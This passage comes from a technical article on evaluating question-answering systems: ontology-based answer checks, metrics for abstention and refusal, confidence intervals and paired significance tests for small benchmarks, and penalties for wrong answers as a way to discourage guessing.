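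- The *data-derived* ontology is an automatic summary of which classes and relations occur together in the data at least five times.
- The *generated* ontologies are by Claude Opus 5.5, which worked from that summary and some sample data. It wrote three with the real names visible and three more with the names masked, so that it couldn't simply recall UniProt's published ontology.

They also tested Allemang and Sequeda's rules, a language model acting as judge, and a simple rule that flags any query with an empty result. The table's last column gives the check's precision, which for the generated ontologies is calculated from the two published rates.

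| Check | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty result | 2.5% | 0.1% | 81% |
| Curated ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% | 17% |
| Data-derived ontology | 8.2% | 3.5% | 30% |
| Generated, version 1 | 6.7% | 3.2% | 28% |
| Generated, version 2 | 8.6% | 6.6% | 19% |
| Generated, version 3 | 43.4% | 24.3% | 25% |
| Generated from masked names | 5.0% | 1.8% | 34% |
| Curated and data-derived together | 19.5% | 17.8% | 17% |
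| Language-model judge | 40.3% | 16.2% | 31% |
| Allemang and Sequeda, six rules | 34.8% | 22.1% | 22% |
| Allemang and Sequeda, all eight | 87.8% | 90.2% | 15% |

The curated ontology flagged about 99 wrong answers and 480 correct ones, so about 17% of its flags were right, hardly better than the 15.5% expected from flagging answers at random. The data-derived ontology wrongly flagged far fewer answers but missed more than 90% of the errors. The three generated versions came from the same instructions, but the share of errors they caught differed more than sixfold.

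Allemang and Sequeda's last two rules reject queries that return internal identifiers instead of readable names. That made sense for business users, but the UniProt models were allowed to answer with identifiers, which probably explains why the full set of rules flagged nine in ten correct answers.

#### Why the checks went wrong

Two annotators examined 32 of the curated checks' false alarms from four public graphs. They agreed that 17 came from a term that the ontology doesn't declare and 11 from reading an axiom as a constraint, as in the vegetarian-dish example. Published ontologies often don't match their own data. UniProt's ontology declares that the values of one property are decimal numbers, although all 139 are integers. On a private graph where most names in the data differed from those in the ontology, the curated check flagged 56% to 73% of the correct answers, depending on the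 model.

Most of the errors that the checks missed were of another kind. Of 64 missed wrong answers, the annotators agreed that 21 followed a wrong path through the graph and 13 had a wrong filter or scope. A query with one of these errors can still satisfy every axiom, because an ontology limits which questions make sense but doesn't specify which one the user asked.

The checks performed better on errors planted in correct queries. The curated ontology caught 60.1% of them and the data-derived one caught 75.6%. But the simple empty-result rule caught 79.2% with no false alarms, because most planted errors made the query return nothing. Real wrong answers nearly always came with plausible rows. When the planted error changed only the query's meaning, for instance by asking for the maximum instead of the minimum, the curated and data-derived ontologies caught none of the 245 cases. The language-model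 judge, which has access to the question, caught all 41 of the cases it was given.

#### What happens after a flag

In the experiment, models had one chance to revise each flagged answer. With the curated check's explanations, they fixed 28 wrong answers and made five correct ones wrong, because they usually kept a correct answer after a false alarm. The judge's flags were right almost twice as often, but the models fixed 40 answers and made 83 correct ones wrong. Whether a check helps therefore depends on how the model reacts to false alarms as well as on the check's precision, so measuring its effect requires counting the answers changed in each direction.

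Across the seven models, accuracy was also 2.1 percentage points higher with the data-derived ontology in the prompt than with the curated one.

### Counting "unknown" verdicts as unflagged

A check in this study can also return "unknown", but the user still gets the answer. The result means that the check was inconclusive, for example because the data don't give an item's class or the query uses a feature that the program doesn't support. In Allemang and Sequeda's system, "unknown" means that the user gets no answer.

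The paper counts these "unknown" verdicts as unflagged. An "unknown" on a wrong answer is therefore a miss and lowers the catch rate, while an "unknown" on a correct answer counts as correctly passed and lowers the false-alarm rate. A check that always returned "unknown" would have a false-alarm rate of zero. Precision stays the same because it depends only on flagged answers.

For the curated ontology, 1.8% of the verdicts were unknown, or about 61 answers. The paper doesn't say how many of those answers were wrong, so leaving them out gives a range instead of a single figure:

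| Treatment of the 61 unknowns | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as unflagged | 99/524 = 18.9% | 480/2,859 = 16.8% |
| Left out, if all were wrong answers | 99/463 = 21.4% | 480/2,859 = 16.8% |
| Left out, if all were correct answers | 99/524 = 18.9% | 480/2,798 = 17.2% |

The choice makes little difference here because the curated ontology remains a weak check in every row. It would matter for a check that was often undecided. A paper can resolve this by reporting unknown verdicts separately for right and wrong answers.

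The rates also leave out a larger group, the 1,027 attempts excluded earlier because they had no checkable query. Judging by the models' published accuracies, nearly all of these failed, so the 524 wrong answers are only about a third of all failures. If every failure were counted, the curated check would have caught about 6% of them.

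## Accuracy, precision and recall, and how the mix of questions moves them

Accuracy, precision and recall depend on the labels and on the share of the test's questions that are answerable. That share was 70% in the invented test of Systems A and B, about half in the SQuAD 2.0 results, and 82.6% in the benchmark of Mishra and colleagues. Test designers choose the share, often for convenience, and a different choice can reverse a ranking even when the systems' behavior hasn't changed.

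### Answering or refusing as the positive class

A test that checks only whether a system answers or refuses has two kinds of error: refusing an answerable question and answering an unanswerable one. As with the pizza photographs, changing the positive class, here from answering to refusing, leaves accuracy the same, because the total number of errors, E, doesn't change. The F1 score does change, because

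F1 = 2TP / (2TP + E),

and TP now counts correct refusals instead of correct decisions to answer. If the test has few unanswerable questions, TP becomes much smaller, and the same errors lower the score much more.

Mishra and colleagues tested four models on 608 answerable and 128 unanswerable questions, before and after training, with prompts of 1,965, 195 and 40 words. The table compares three of the 24 runs with two systems that ignore the question. The counts follow from the published refusal rates.

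| System | Unanswerable, refused | Answerable, refused | Accuracy | F1 for answering | F1 for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 0 | 0 | 0.826 | 0.905 | 0 |
| Always refuses | 128 | 608 | 0.174 | 0 | 0.296 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained, 40 words | 2 | 1 | 0.827 | 0.905 | 0.031 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained, 1,965 words | 81 | 169 | 0.707 | 0.803 | 0.429 |
| Mistral-7B, trained, 1,965 words | 128 | 54 | 0.927 | 0.954 | 0.826 |

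Two different measures happen to equal 0.826. A system that always answers has an accuracy of 608/736, which is the share of answerable questions and depends only on the benchmark. Mistral refused all 128 unanswerable questions and 54 answerable ones, so its F1 for refusing is (2 × 128) / (2 × 128 + 54), or 256/310. This was the lowest refusal F1 of any trained model. The matching figures do not mean that training achieved nothing, because a system that always answers has a refusal F1 of zero.

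With the long prompt, the untrained Qwen model had the best refusal F1 of any untrained run, 0.429, but the lowest accuracy of all 24 runs. It refused 81 of the unanswerable questions, but also 169 answerable ones. With the short prompt, it almost never refused, and its accuracy was 12 points higher.

The baseline F1 for refusing also depends on the share of unanswerable questions. A system that refuses every question scores 0.296 here, which is higher than seven of the 12 untrained runs. It would score 0.667 if half of the questions were unanswerable.

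The choice of positive class also affects how large an improvement looks. Mishra and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in two ways, either on final answers alone or on answers preceded by an assessment of each document. With the 40-word prompt, the assessments reduced the number of wrong decisions from 61 to 18:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Answers alone | With assessments | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
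| Accuracy | 91.7% | 97.6% | 5.8 |
| F1 for answering | 94.8% | 98.5% | 3.7 |
| F1 for refusing | 79.6% | 93.4% | 13.8 |

All three gains come from the same 43 avoided errors. Refusal is a sensible positive class for research on refusing, because the many answerable questions would otherwise hide most of the effect. But a paper has to name its positive class, as this one does, or readers can't compare its F1 scores with other papers' scores.

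### When System B overtakes System A

System A responded properly to 71.4% of the answerable questions and 70% of the unanswerable ones, against 82.9% and 0% for System B. Suppose these rates stay fixed while the share of answerable questions, p, varies. Counting a wrong answer as an error, overall accuracy is

- System A: 0.714p + 0.700(1 − p)
- System B: 0.829p

A and B are equally accurate when 0.700(1 − p) = 0.114p, where p is the share of questions that are answerable. This gives p = 0.700/0.814, or about 86%, and A leads when the share is lower. On average, each unanswerable question adds 0.7 correct responses to A's lead and each answerable one subtracts 0.114, so B needs more than six answerable questions for every unanswerable one to lead.

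The table also gives precision, here the share of a system's answers that are right:

| Answerable questions | Accuracy, A | Accuracy, B | Precision, A | Precision, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70.7% | 41.4% | 63.3% | 41.4% |
| 70% | 71.0% | 58.0% | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| 86% | 71.2% | 71.3% | 81.4% | 71.3% |
| 95% | 71.4% | 78.7% | 84.6% | 78.7% |
| 100% | 71.4% | 82.9% | 86.2% | 82.9% |

A's accuracy barely changes, only because A does about equally well on both types of question. Its precision rises from 63% to 86% because fewer unanswerable questions give it fewer chances to give an unsupported answer. Recall stays the same for both systems because it excludes unanswerable questions.

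A developer can use the same formulas to adapt a test to a real service. If the ontology covers 95% of the questions in a log from users, B would respond properly more often than A. Whether that makes B the better system also depends on how much harm an invented answer does.

The calculation assumes that each system's rates would stay the same, which is reasonable if the new mix contains the same kinds of question. But unanswerable questions vary greatly in difficulty. For example, a system that abstains when the context lacks a price may still make up a topping that the context doesn't mention.

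In the benchmark of Mishra and colleagues, the unanswerable questions and the training examples of refusals come from one collection, and the answerable questions come from another. The trained models refused 90% to 100% of the unanswerable questions, but they may have done so partly by learning to recognise the collection. They also responded to the evidence. When they refused an answerable question, on average 12% to 20% of the documents supplied were supporting documents, compared with 41% to 43% when they answered. Their refusal rates might still be lower for unanswerable questions from elsewhere.

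### Balanced accuracy

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of accuracy on answerable questions and accuracy on unanswerable ones. System A scores (71.4% + 70%) / 2 = 70.7% and System B scores (82.9% + 0%) / 2 = 41.4%. Changing the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions doesn't change these scores.

In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend using balanced accuracy to choose a judge. They want a score that does not depend on how common each class is, stays the same if the positive and negative classes swap names, and takes both classes into account. Accuracy fails the first requirement, and F1 fails all three.

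In one of their examples, two judges label the same 1,000 responses, of which 83 break a rule:

| | Stricter judge | More lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| Acceptable responses flagged, of 917 | 133 | 69 |
| Accuracy | 84.7% | 89.5% |
| F1 | 45.2% | 47.2% |
| Balanced accuracy | 80.7% | 74.6% |

Accuracy and F1 favour the lenient judge, while balanced accuracy favours the strict one. Collot and colleagues argue that the strict judge is better for comparing models. Suppose a judge catches a share TPR of the true cases and wrongly flags a share FPR of the others. If the true cases make up a share x of a model's responses, the judge reports

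y = TPR · x + FPR · (1 − x).

When two models differ by Δx, their judged scores therefore differ by (TPR − FPR) · Δx. TPR − FPR is *Youden's J*. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1) / 2, so it always ranks judges in the same order as J. J is 0.61 for the strict judge and 0.49 for the lenient one.

The same formula applies to a judge that labels abstentions. If one system abstains on 40% of the questions and another on 60%, a judge with a J of 0.61 would measure the 20-point gap as about 12 points. But the formula holds only if the judge has the same error rates on both systems. The keyword rule in the MARO experiment might not have met that condition, because it suited one system's wording better.

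#### What balanced accuracy hides

Balanced accuracy is the accuracy a model would have if exactly half of the questions were unanswerable, so the score still reflects a particular mix. It may be of little use to a service whose users rarely ask about anything outside the ontology.

The score can also favour a useless system. A system that abstains on every question gets 0% of the answerable questions right and 100% of the unanswerable ones, so it scores 50%. System B scores only 41.4%, although it gives 58 correct answers. The comparison is unfair to B because a system must answer correctly to get credit on an answerable question, but only has to abstain on an unanswerable one. If the score ignores correctness and checks only whether the system was right to answer or abstain, always answering and always abstaining both get 50%.

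Balanced accuracy is also unstable when a test has few unanswerable questions, because those questions determine half of the score. In a test with 90 answerable and 10 unanswerable questions, one more invented answer to an unanswerable question lowers accuracy by one point but balanced accuracy by five.

Publishing the two accuracies separately avoids these problems and lets readers calculate the overall accuracy for any mix. But if each system is more accurate on one type of question, as A and B are, the two numbers don't determine which is better overall. They also don't separate wrong answers from false refusals, which is another reason to publish all five outcomes.

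### A high score for near-total silence

Accuracy on unanswerable questions is often the main result reported in work on abstention. Taken alone, it rewards never answering, as the published results for the LatWeave system illustrate.

*Meet, Compare, or Abstain* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes LatWeave, which resembles a system that queries an ontology. A language model extracts facts from documents and arranges their values from general to specific, as in animal, mammal and whale. A language model also translates each question into a set of conditions, and an ordinary program looks for entries that satisfy all of them. The program finds the whale when it searches for aquatic mammals, but abstains when it searches for whales that live on land, because no entry matches.

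Ren and colleagues tested abstention on 130 questions from IIRC, a reading test whose question writers could not see all of the relevant documents. Of these questions, 95 were answerable and 35 were not. A system that never answers makes a useful comparison:

| | LatWeave | Never answering |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable and right | 1 | 0 |
| Answerable and wrong | 1 | 0 |
| Answerable and withheld | 93 | 95 |
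| Unanswerable and withheld | 34 | 35 |
| Unanswerable and answered | 1 | 0 |
| Accuracy on unanswerable questions | 97.1% | 100% |
| Overall accuracy | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 49.1% | 50% |

LatWeave abstained on 97.1% of the unanswerable questions and 97.9% of the answerable ones, so the user could not tell from an abstention whether the documents contained the answer. The same pattern appeared on the 1,171 questions used for development, so a small sample does not explain it. LatWeave abstained on 307 of the 312 unanswerable questions in that set and correctly answered six of the 859 answerable ones.

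The paper also reports a "precision measure" of 0.9437. This is the abstention rate on unanswerable questions multiplied by one minus the "leak rate", the share of those questions that the system answered. But every unanswerable question is either withheld or leaked, so both factors are 34/35, and the measure is the same number squared:

(34/35) × (1 − 1/35) = (34/35)² = 0.9437

Squaring abstention accuracy adds no information, but it makes improvements look larger. When the researchers cleaned up the extracted values, abstention accuracy on the unanswerable development questions rose by 3.5 points, from 0.948 to 0.983, while the precision measure rose by 6.7 points, from 0.899 to 0.966. The measure also differs from precision in the usual sense, which is the share of given answers that are right. LatWeave gave three answers and got one right, so its precision in that sense was 33%.

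Ren and colleagues report accuracy on answerable questions separately, and they attribute the low figure to a cautious design. That is partly fair, because a system can't answer from facts it never extracted. But LatWeave's data contained the correct answer for 50 of the 93 answerable questions it declined to answer. LatWeave also does much better on other tests. On 1,258 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions follow templates, its answers matched the reference 86.5% of the time.

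A combined score can hide the same problem. CATS-Balanced, defined by Mishra and colleagues, gives equal weight to five types of question. In four of them, unanswerable questions supply half of the type's score. Unanswerable questions make up 17.4% of the benchmark but 40% of the combined score, so a system that refused everything would score 0.400. Only three of the 12 untrained runs did better. The researchers point out that a system can reach this score without giving a usable answer, and they list the components separately in their main results.

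A simple safeguard is to report the abstention rates on answerable and unanswerable questions side by side. LatWeave abstained on 97.9% of answerable questions and 97.1% of unanswerable ones. The trained Mistral model abstained on 8.9% and 100%, respectively, which shows that it distinguished between the two kinds of question.

### Ten correct refusals out of ten

Tests often include only a few unanswerable questions. The MARO experiment had ten, and the simple system refused all of them. That does not show it would refuse every such question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends treating a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger set that someone might have asked. The test result then estimates the system's rate on the larger set, and a 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values.

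The textbook method adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error for a rate r measured on n questions is √(r(1 − r)/n). At ten out of ten, r is 1 and the standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend better methods for small tests:

| Method | 95% interval for 10 out of 10 |
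|---|---|
| Textbook formula | 100% to 100% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 69.2% to 100% |
| Wilson | 72.2% to 100% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 71.5% to 99.8% |

The lower end of the exact interval is 69.2%, the success rate at which ten successes in a row would happen only 2.5% of the time (0.692¹⁰ = 0.025). A system that invents an answer to three in ten unanswerable questions could therefore still get a perfect score on this test.

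Bowyer and colleagues checked the methods on simulated tests where they knew the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95%, while the exact interval tended to be wider than necessary. Standard software computes all three, so there is little reason to use the textbook formula on a small test.

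More questions narrow the interval, but slowly. System A's 21 correct abstentions out of 30 give a Wilson interval of 52% to 83%. Measuring a rate near 70% to within ten points either way takes about 80 questions, and narrowing that to five points takes about 320. Only unanswerable questions count towards these totals, so a test with thousands of answerable questions can still measure abstention imprecisely if few of its questions are unanswerable.

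F1 is not a simple average, so these formulas don't apply to it. Bowyer and colleagues generate many sets of shares for true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, all compatible with the observed counts. They calculate F1 for each set and take the middle 95% of the results. For System A's refusals, with an F1 of 66.7%, this gives an interval of roughly 51% to 78%.

#### Repeated runs and related questions

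The simple system refused the same ten questions in all three runs. This counts as 10 out of 10, and treating it as 30 out of 30 would wrongly raise the lower end of the exact interval from 69% to 88%. The repeated runs show that the system behaves consistently on those ten questions, but not how it would handle other questions. One way to avoid this error is to merge the runs into a single result per question. *DRBENCHER* (2026), a benchmark in which models look up facts and calculate with them, does this by majority vote over three runs.

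Closely related questions cause a similar problem. If a test asks for the prices of 30 pizzas, a system that notices one missing price will probably notice them all, so the 30 questions give little more information than one would. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* suggests reporting the number of groups of related questions along with the number of questions, and widening the interval to allow for the groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the usual formula for widening the interval worked poorly on small tests, and only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups gave reliable intervals.

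### Comparing two systems on the same questions

On the 70 answerable questions, System A's Wilson interval is 60% to 81% and System B's is 72% to 90%. The intervals overlap, and a standard test that treats the two results as coming from separate sets of questions gives a *p-value* of about 0.10, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 10% of the time if the systems were equally good. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test does not show that B is better.

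But both systems answered the same questions, and their results differed only on the 12 where A abstained, of which B got eight right. A *paired test* uses these question-by-question results. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a study of a Yiddish language model, explains that pairing makes a test more powerful because it controls for how hard each question is.

The usual paired test for right-or-wrong results is McNemar's. It ignores the questions on which both systems were right or both wrong, and counts two kinds of disagreement:

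- b, the questions that only the first system got right;
- c, the questions that only the second system got right.

B won all eight disagreements on the answerable questions. If the systems were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the probability of eight tosses all landing on the same side is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or about 0.008. The paired test therefore gives strong evidence that B is better on answerable questions.

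For larger numbers, *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses an approximate version of the test:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

The difference is significant at the 0.05 level if χ² exceeds 3.84. Over all 100 questions, A alone was right on 21, all of them unanswerable, and B alone was right on eight. This gives χ² = 12²/29 = 4.97, so A's lead of 71% to 58% is significant for this mix of questions. If more than 86% of the questions were answerable, a large enough test would find a significant lead for B instead, so the mix has to be chosen on grounds other than significance.

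Pairing also changes one conclusion about the benchmark of Mishra and colleagues. They treat differences below 0.034 as uninformative, and no untrained model beat the 0.826 accuracy of always answering by more than that. The best, Qwen2.5-32B, reached 0.855. With the long prompt, it correctly refused 31 unanswerable questions and wrongly refused ten answerable ones. A system that always answers would get the 31 wrong and the ten right. McNemar's test on these counts gives a p-value of 0.0015, so Qwen2.5-32B was slightly better than always answering at deciding when to answer.

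In *DRBENCHER*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1% and Gemini Flash 18.4% on the same 268 questions, but the difference was not statistically significant in a paired test (p = 0.243). The difference between Claude and GPT-5.2, which scored 10.6%, was significant.

Readers can't run a paired test from published accuracies alone. If one system gets 50 of 70 questions right and another gets 58, they might disagree on eight questions, all in favour of the second system. They might also disagree on 32, with 20 in favour of the second and 12 against. The p-value is 0.008 in the first case and about 0.22 in the second. To tell the two cases apart, readers need the result for each question, which *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* publishes for all 19 of its models.

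## What an abstention is worth

Accuracy gives a false refusal and a wrong answer the same score, zero. Users rarely see the two as equal, because they can look elsewhere after a refusal but may act on a wrong answer. A scorer can account for this by deducting points for wrong answers. The size of the penalty then determines how sure a system should be before it answers.

### From free guesses to a break-even point

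Suppose the context contains the answer, and a model's best answer has probability p of being right. Accuracy gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so answering scores p points on average and abstaining scores 0. Even a model with a 2% chance of being right should guess, because a wrong answer scores the same as an abstention.

Now let a wrong answer lose k points, while an abstention still scores 0. Answering beats abstaining when

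p − k(1 − p) > 0, which is the same as p > k / (1 + k).

| Penalty for a wrong answer (k) | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |

A test can apply the same rule without negative marks. Adding k to every score and dividing by 1 + k keeps a right answer at 1 point, raises a wrong answer to 0 and raises an abstention to k / (1 + k). With k = 3, an abstention earns three quarters of a point, and the break-even point is still 75%.

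### When the context may lack the answer

Many tests of grounded answers also give a point for abstaining on an unanswerable question. Let u be the chance that the context lacks the answer. Abstaining then earns u points on average instead of 0. Any answer to an unanswerable question loses k points, so p is now the chance that the context has the answer and the model gets it right. Answering is the better choice when

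p > (k + u) / (1 + k).

With no penalty, this becomes p > u. Guessing is no longer free, because it gives up the point for a correct abstention.

For example, a model might assign a 30% chance to the context lacking the answer, and a 90% chance to reading the answer correctly if it is there. An answer then has a 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% chance of being right. If k is 1 and abstentions earn nothing, the break-even probability is 50%, so the model should answer. If correct abstentions earn one point, the break-even probability rises to (1 + 0.3) / 2 = 65%, so the model should abstain.

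Even a model that never misreads its context should abstain if the answer is likely enough to be missing. The table gives the highest value of u at which such a model should still answer:

| k | Correct abstention earns 0 | Correct abstention earns 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | 25% | 20% |
| 9 | 10% | 9% |

The point awarded for a correct abstention greatly affects the choice between answering and abstaining when the penalty for a wrong answer is small, but hardly affects it when the penalty is nine points.

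### Systems A and B with a penalty

System A gave 50 right answers and 17 wrong or unsupported ones, and System B gave 58 and 42. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong or unsupported answer loses k points, A scores 50 − 17k and B scores 58 − 42k. A scores higher when k is above 8/25, or 0.32.

| k | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 58 |
| 0.32 | 44.6 | 44.6 |
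| 1 | 33 | 16 |
| 3 | −1 | −68 |
| 9 | −103 | −320 |

The figure of 0.32 comes from the 33 questions that B answered and A did not. B got eight of them right, or 24%, which is the break-even confidence for a penalty of 0.32. With any higher penalty, those extra answers lose more points than they earn.

At k = 3, a system that never answers scores 0 and beats A, because only 74.6% of A's answers are right and A would need 75% to match that score.

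The penalty k at which A overtakes B depends on which questions are in the test. On the 70 answerable questions alone, A scores 50 − 8k and B scores 58 − 12k, so B leads when k is below 2. If the test includes all 100 questions and gives a point for each correct abstention, A scores 71 − 17k and leads at every penalty, even zero.

Real products can change places too. Do Rosario and colleagues scored their three commercial products with several penalties, again counting every unsupported answer as wrong. The penalised scores are points per question:

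| Product | Accuracy | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 0.925 | 0.862 | 0.757 |
| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.916 | 0.793 | 0.588 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 0.840 | 0.767 | 0.645 |

Gemini has the highest accuracy, but OpenAI leads at every penalty tested. Gemini and CustomGPT.ai swap ranks at a penalty of about 5.6, and their difference at k = 4 could be due to chance. The 18 questions with missing answers were 1.8% of the test but account for 53 of the 123 answers for which Gemini lost points.

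### Do right-or-wrong tests teach models to guess?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models still invent answers partly because tests don't penalize wrong guesses. They start with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model that has rarely seen them can't tell true dates from false ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the researchers expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

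Later training could teach the model to abstain when it lacks the answer. But developers choose data, methods and models partly by benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks. Nine grade responses as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score lower than an answer with factual errors. A training method that replaces false answers with abstentions can therefore appear to make a model worse.

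The researchers tested this last step in a later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Four models answered 4,326 short factual questions from a benchmark called SimpleQA. A simple check then had each model answer twice, compare its two answers, and abstain if they disagreed. The rates of wrong answers below follow from the published scores:

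| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but it lowered every model's accuracy. With a penalty of 1, the check raised every model's score.

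Accuracy can favour a model that guesses over one that abstains, as with two smaller models. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but a penalty of 0.09 for each wrong answer would reverse the order. When both models were instructed always to guess, GPT-5-mini had the higher accuracy, 21.8% against 20.2%.

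#### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose that test instructions state the penalty for wrong answers. An instruction might ask the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a wrong answer loses 3 points and "I don't know" scores 0. (The 2025 paper lists the penalty for 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3, the figure in the *Nature* version.) Some school examinations have long worked this way, including earlier versions of the American SAT. The researchers want the rule added to established benchmarks because they expect a separate hallucination test to have less influence than the many tests that reward guessing.

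Stating the penalty for wrong answers also makes comparisons fairer, because a single model can then adjust how often it abstains and rank first at every penalty. When the test doesn't state the penalty, models that abstain often will do well if it is high, and models that rarely abstain will do well if it is low.

In the *Nature* experiment, models adapted somewhat to a stated penalty. Without the check, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 points per question and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22 when the question stated a penalty of 1. But with stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by never answering. Stating the penalty can't fully correct a model that overestimates its chance of being right. These queries date from February 2026, and newer models may judge their chances better.

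When the penalty was stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. At zero, the instructions forbade abstaining, so the check picked the better of the two answers instead of withholding them. That gain shows that comparing two answers can raise accuracy, which is a different benefit from knowing when to abstain.

#### Limits of the argument

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), which makes a similar case about incentives, points out that the argument is stronger for multiple-choice tests than for open questions. On a question with four options, a blind guess earns 0.25 points on average. On an open question, guessing raises the expected score only if the model has some idea of the answer. The paper also points out that a new scoring rule directly changes what a model learns only if the benchmark is also used as training data.

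A proof that guessing maximises a score doesn't show how much of models' guessing the score causes. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions, so a developer can produce a cautious model even though most prominent benchmarks penalise caution. Measuring the effect would require training similar models under different scoring rules.

Another difficulty is that people seldom attach a penalty to their questions. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* acknowledges that tests without a stated penalty are closer to ordinary use. To measure how cautious each product was as sold, do Rosario and colleagues left the penalties out of the prompts and applied them afterwards.

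For answers from an ontology, the argument applies fully to tests with only answerable questions. Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since a model whose search finds nothing can still gain by guessing. But the proof assumes that every abstention scores zero. A test that gives credit for noticing a missing answer already discourages some guesses, as the condition p > u shows.

### Risk and coverage

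The break-even rule is much older than language models. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) traces it to C. K. Chow, who worked out the best trade-off between errors and refusals for a program that classifies cases and may decline some of them. This "reject option" suits tasks where a person can handle the hard cases.

Chow's rule (1970) assigns a loss of c to each rejected case and a loss of 1 to each error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with c = 0.2, where the program names a class only if that class's probability is above 80%. A penalty of k = 4 gives the same break-even point, because k = (1 − c) / c.

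*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes such programs with two numbers. *Coverage* is the share of cases the program answers, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers. System A has 67% coverage and a selective risk of 17/67, or 25.4%, while System B has 100% coverage and a selective risk of 42%.

If a system attaches a confidence score to each answer, a scorer can calculate both numbers for every possible cut-off. Suppose a system answers ten questions. From most to least confident, its first three answers are right, the fourth is wrong, the next two are right, the seventh is wrong, the eighth is right, and the last two are wrong. Keeping only the most confident answers gives these results:

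| Answers kept | Coverage | Wrong | Selective risk | Points, k = 1 | Points, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 0 | 0% | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 60% | 1 | 17% | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 100% | 4 | 40% | 2 | −6 |

Plotting risk against coverage for all ten cut-offs gives the *risk–coverage curve*. The penalty k determines the best point on it. With k = 1, the system should give six or eight answers, and with k = 3, only three.

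*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains how to summarise the curve by the area under it, which is the average of the selective risks at all the cut-offs. The area here is 18.9%. It would be 11.3% if all the right answers ranked above all the wrong ones, and about 40% on average if confidence were unrelated to being right. The area measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but it gives equal weight to every level of coverage, including levels that nobody would use. A developer who has settled on a penalty needs only one point on the curve.

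If A and B are the same model with different instructions, they could be two points on one curve, and they would differ in settings rather than ability. A scorer who has the whole curve can compare systems at the same coverage.

Unanswerable questions change how to read the curve. In the test of A and B, 30 of the 100 questions have no answer in the ontology, so any system with full coverage has a selective risk of at least 30%. The ideal system answers only the other 70, so its coverage is 70%.

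Language models don't always give a usable confidence score. An evaluator can instead measure how often repeated answers agree, or ask the same questions with several stated penalties, as in the *Nature* experiment, and plot the coverage and risk at each penalty.

### How published scores treat an abstention

Some researchers extend accuracy to include abstentions. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) counts a response as accurate if it is a correct answer or a correct abstention, and defines a hallucination as an answer given when the model should have abstained. A wrong answer to an answerable question therefore lowers accuracy but is not a hallucination. The paper reports 96% to 98% accuracy on 50 items for its system, which combines an instruction to abstain with a separate check, but two of the three models still refused 10% of the answerable items.

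Other scores penalise wrong answers. *CRAG* (2024), a benchmark for systems that retrieve information, gives 1 point for a perfect answer, 0.5 for a useful answer with minor errors, 0 for a missing answer and −1 for an incorrect one, and calls the average "truthfulness". Missing answers include "I don't know", requests for clarification and system errors such as an empty response, so a crash scores the same as a deliberate abstention. "Effective reliability", one of the measures collected in *Know Your Limits*, also subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones and divides by the number of questions.

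AA-Omniscience is a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define its index as

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions.

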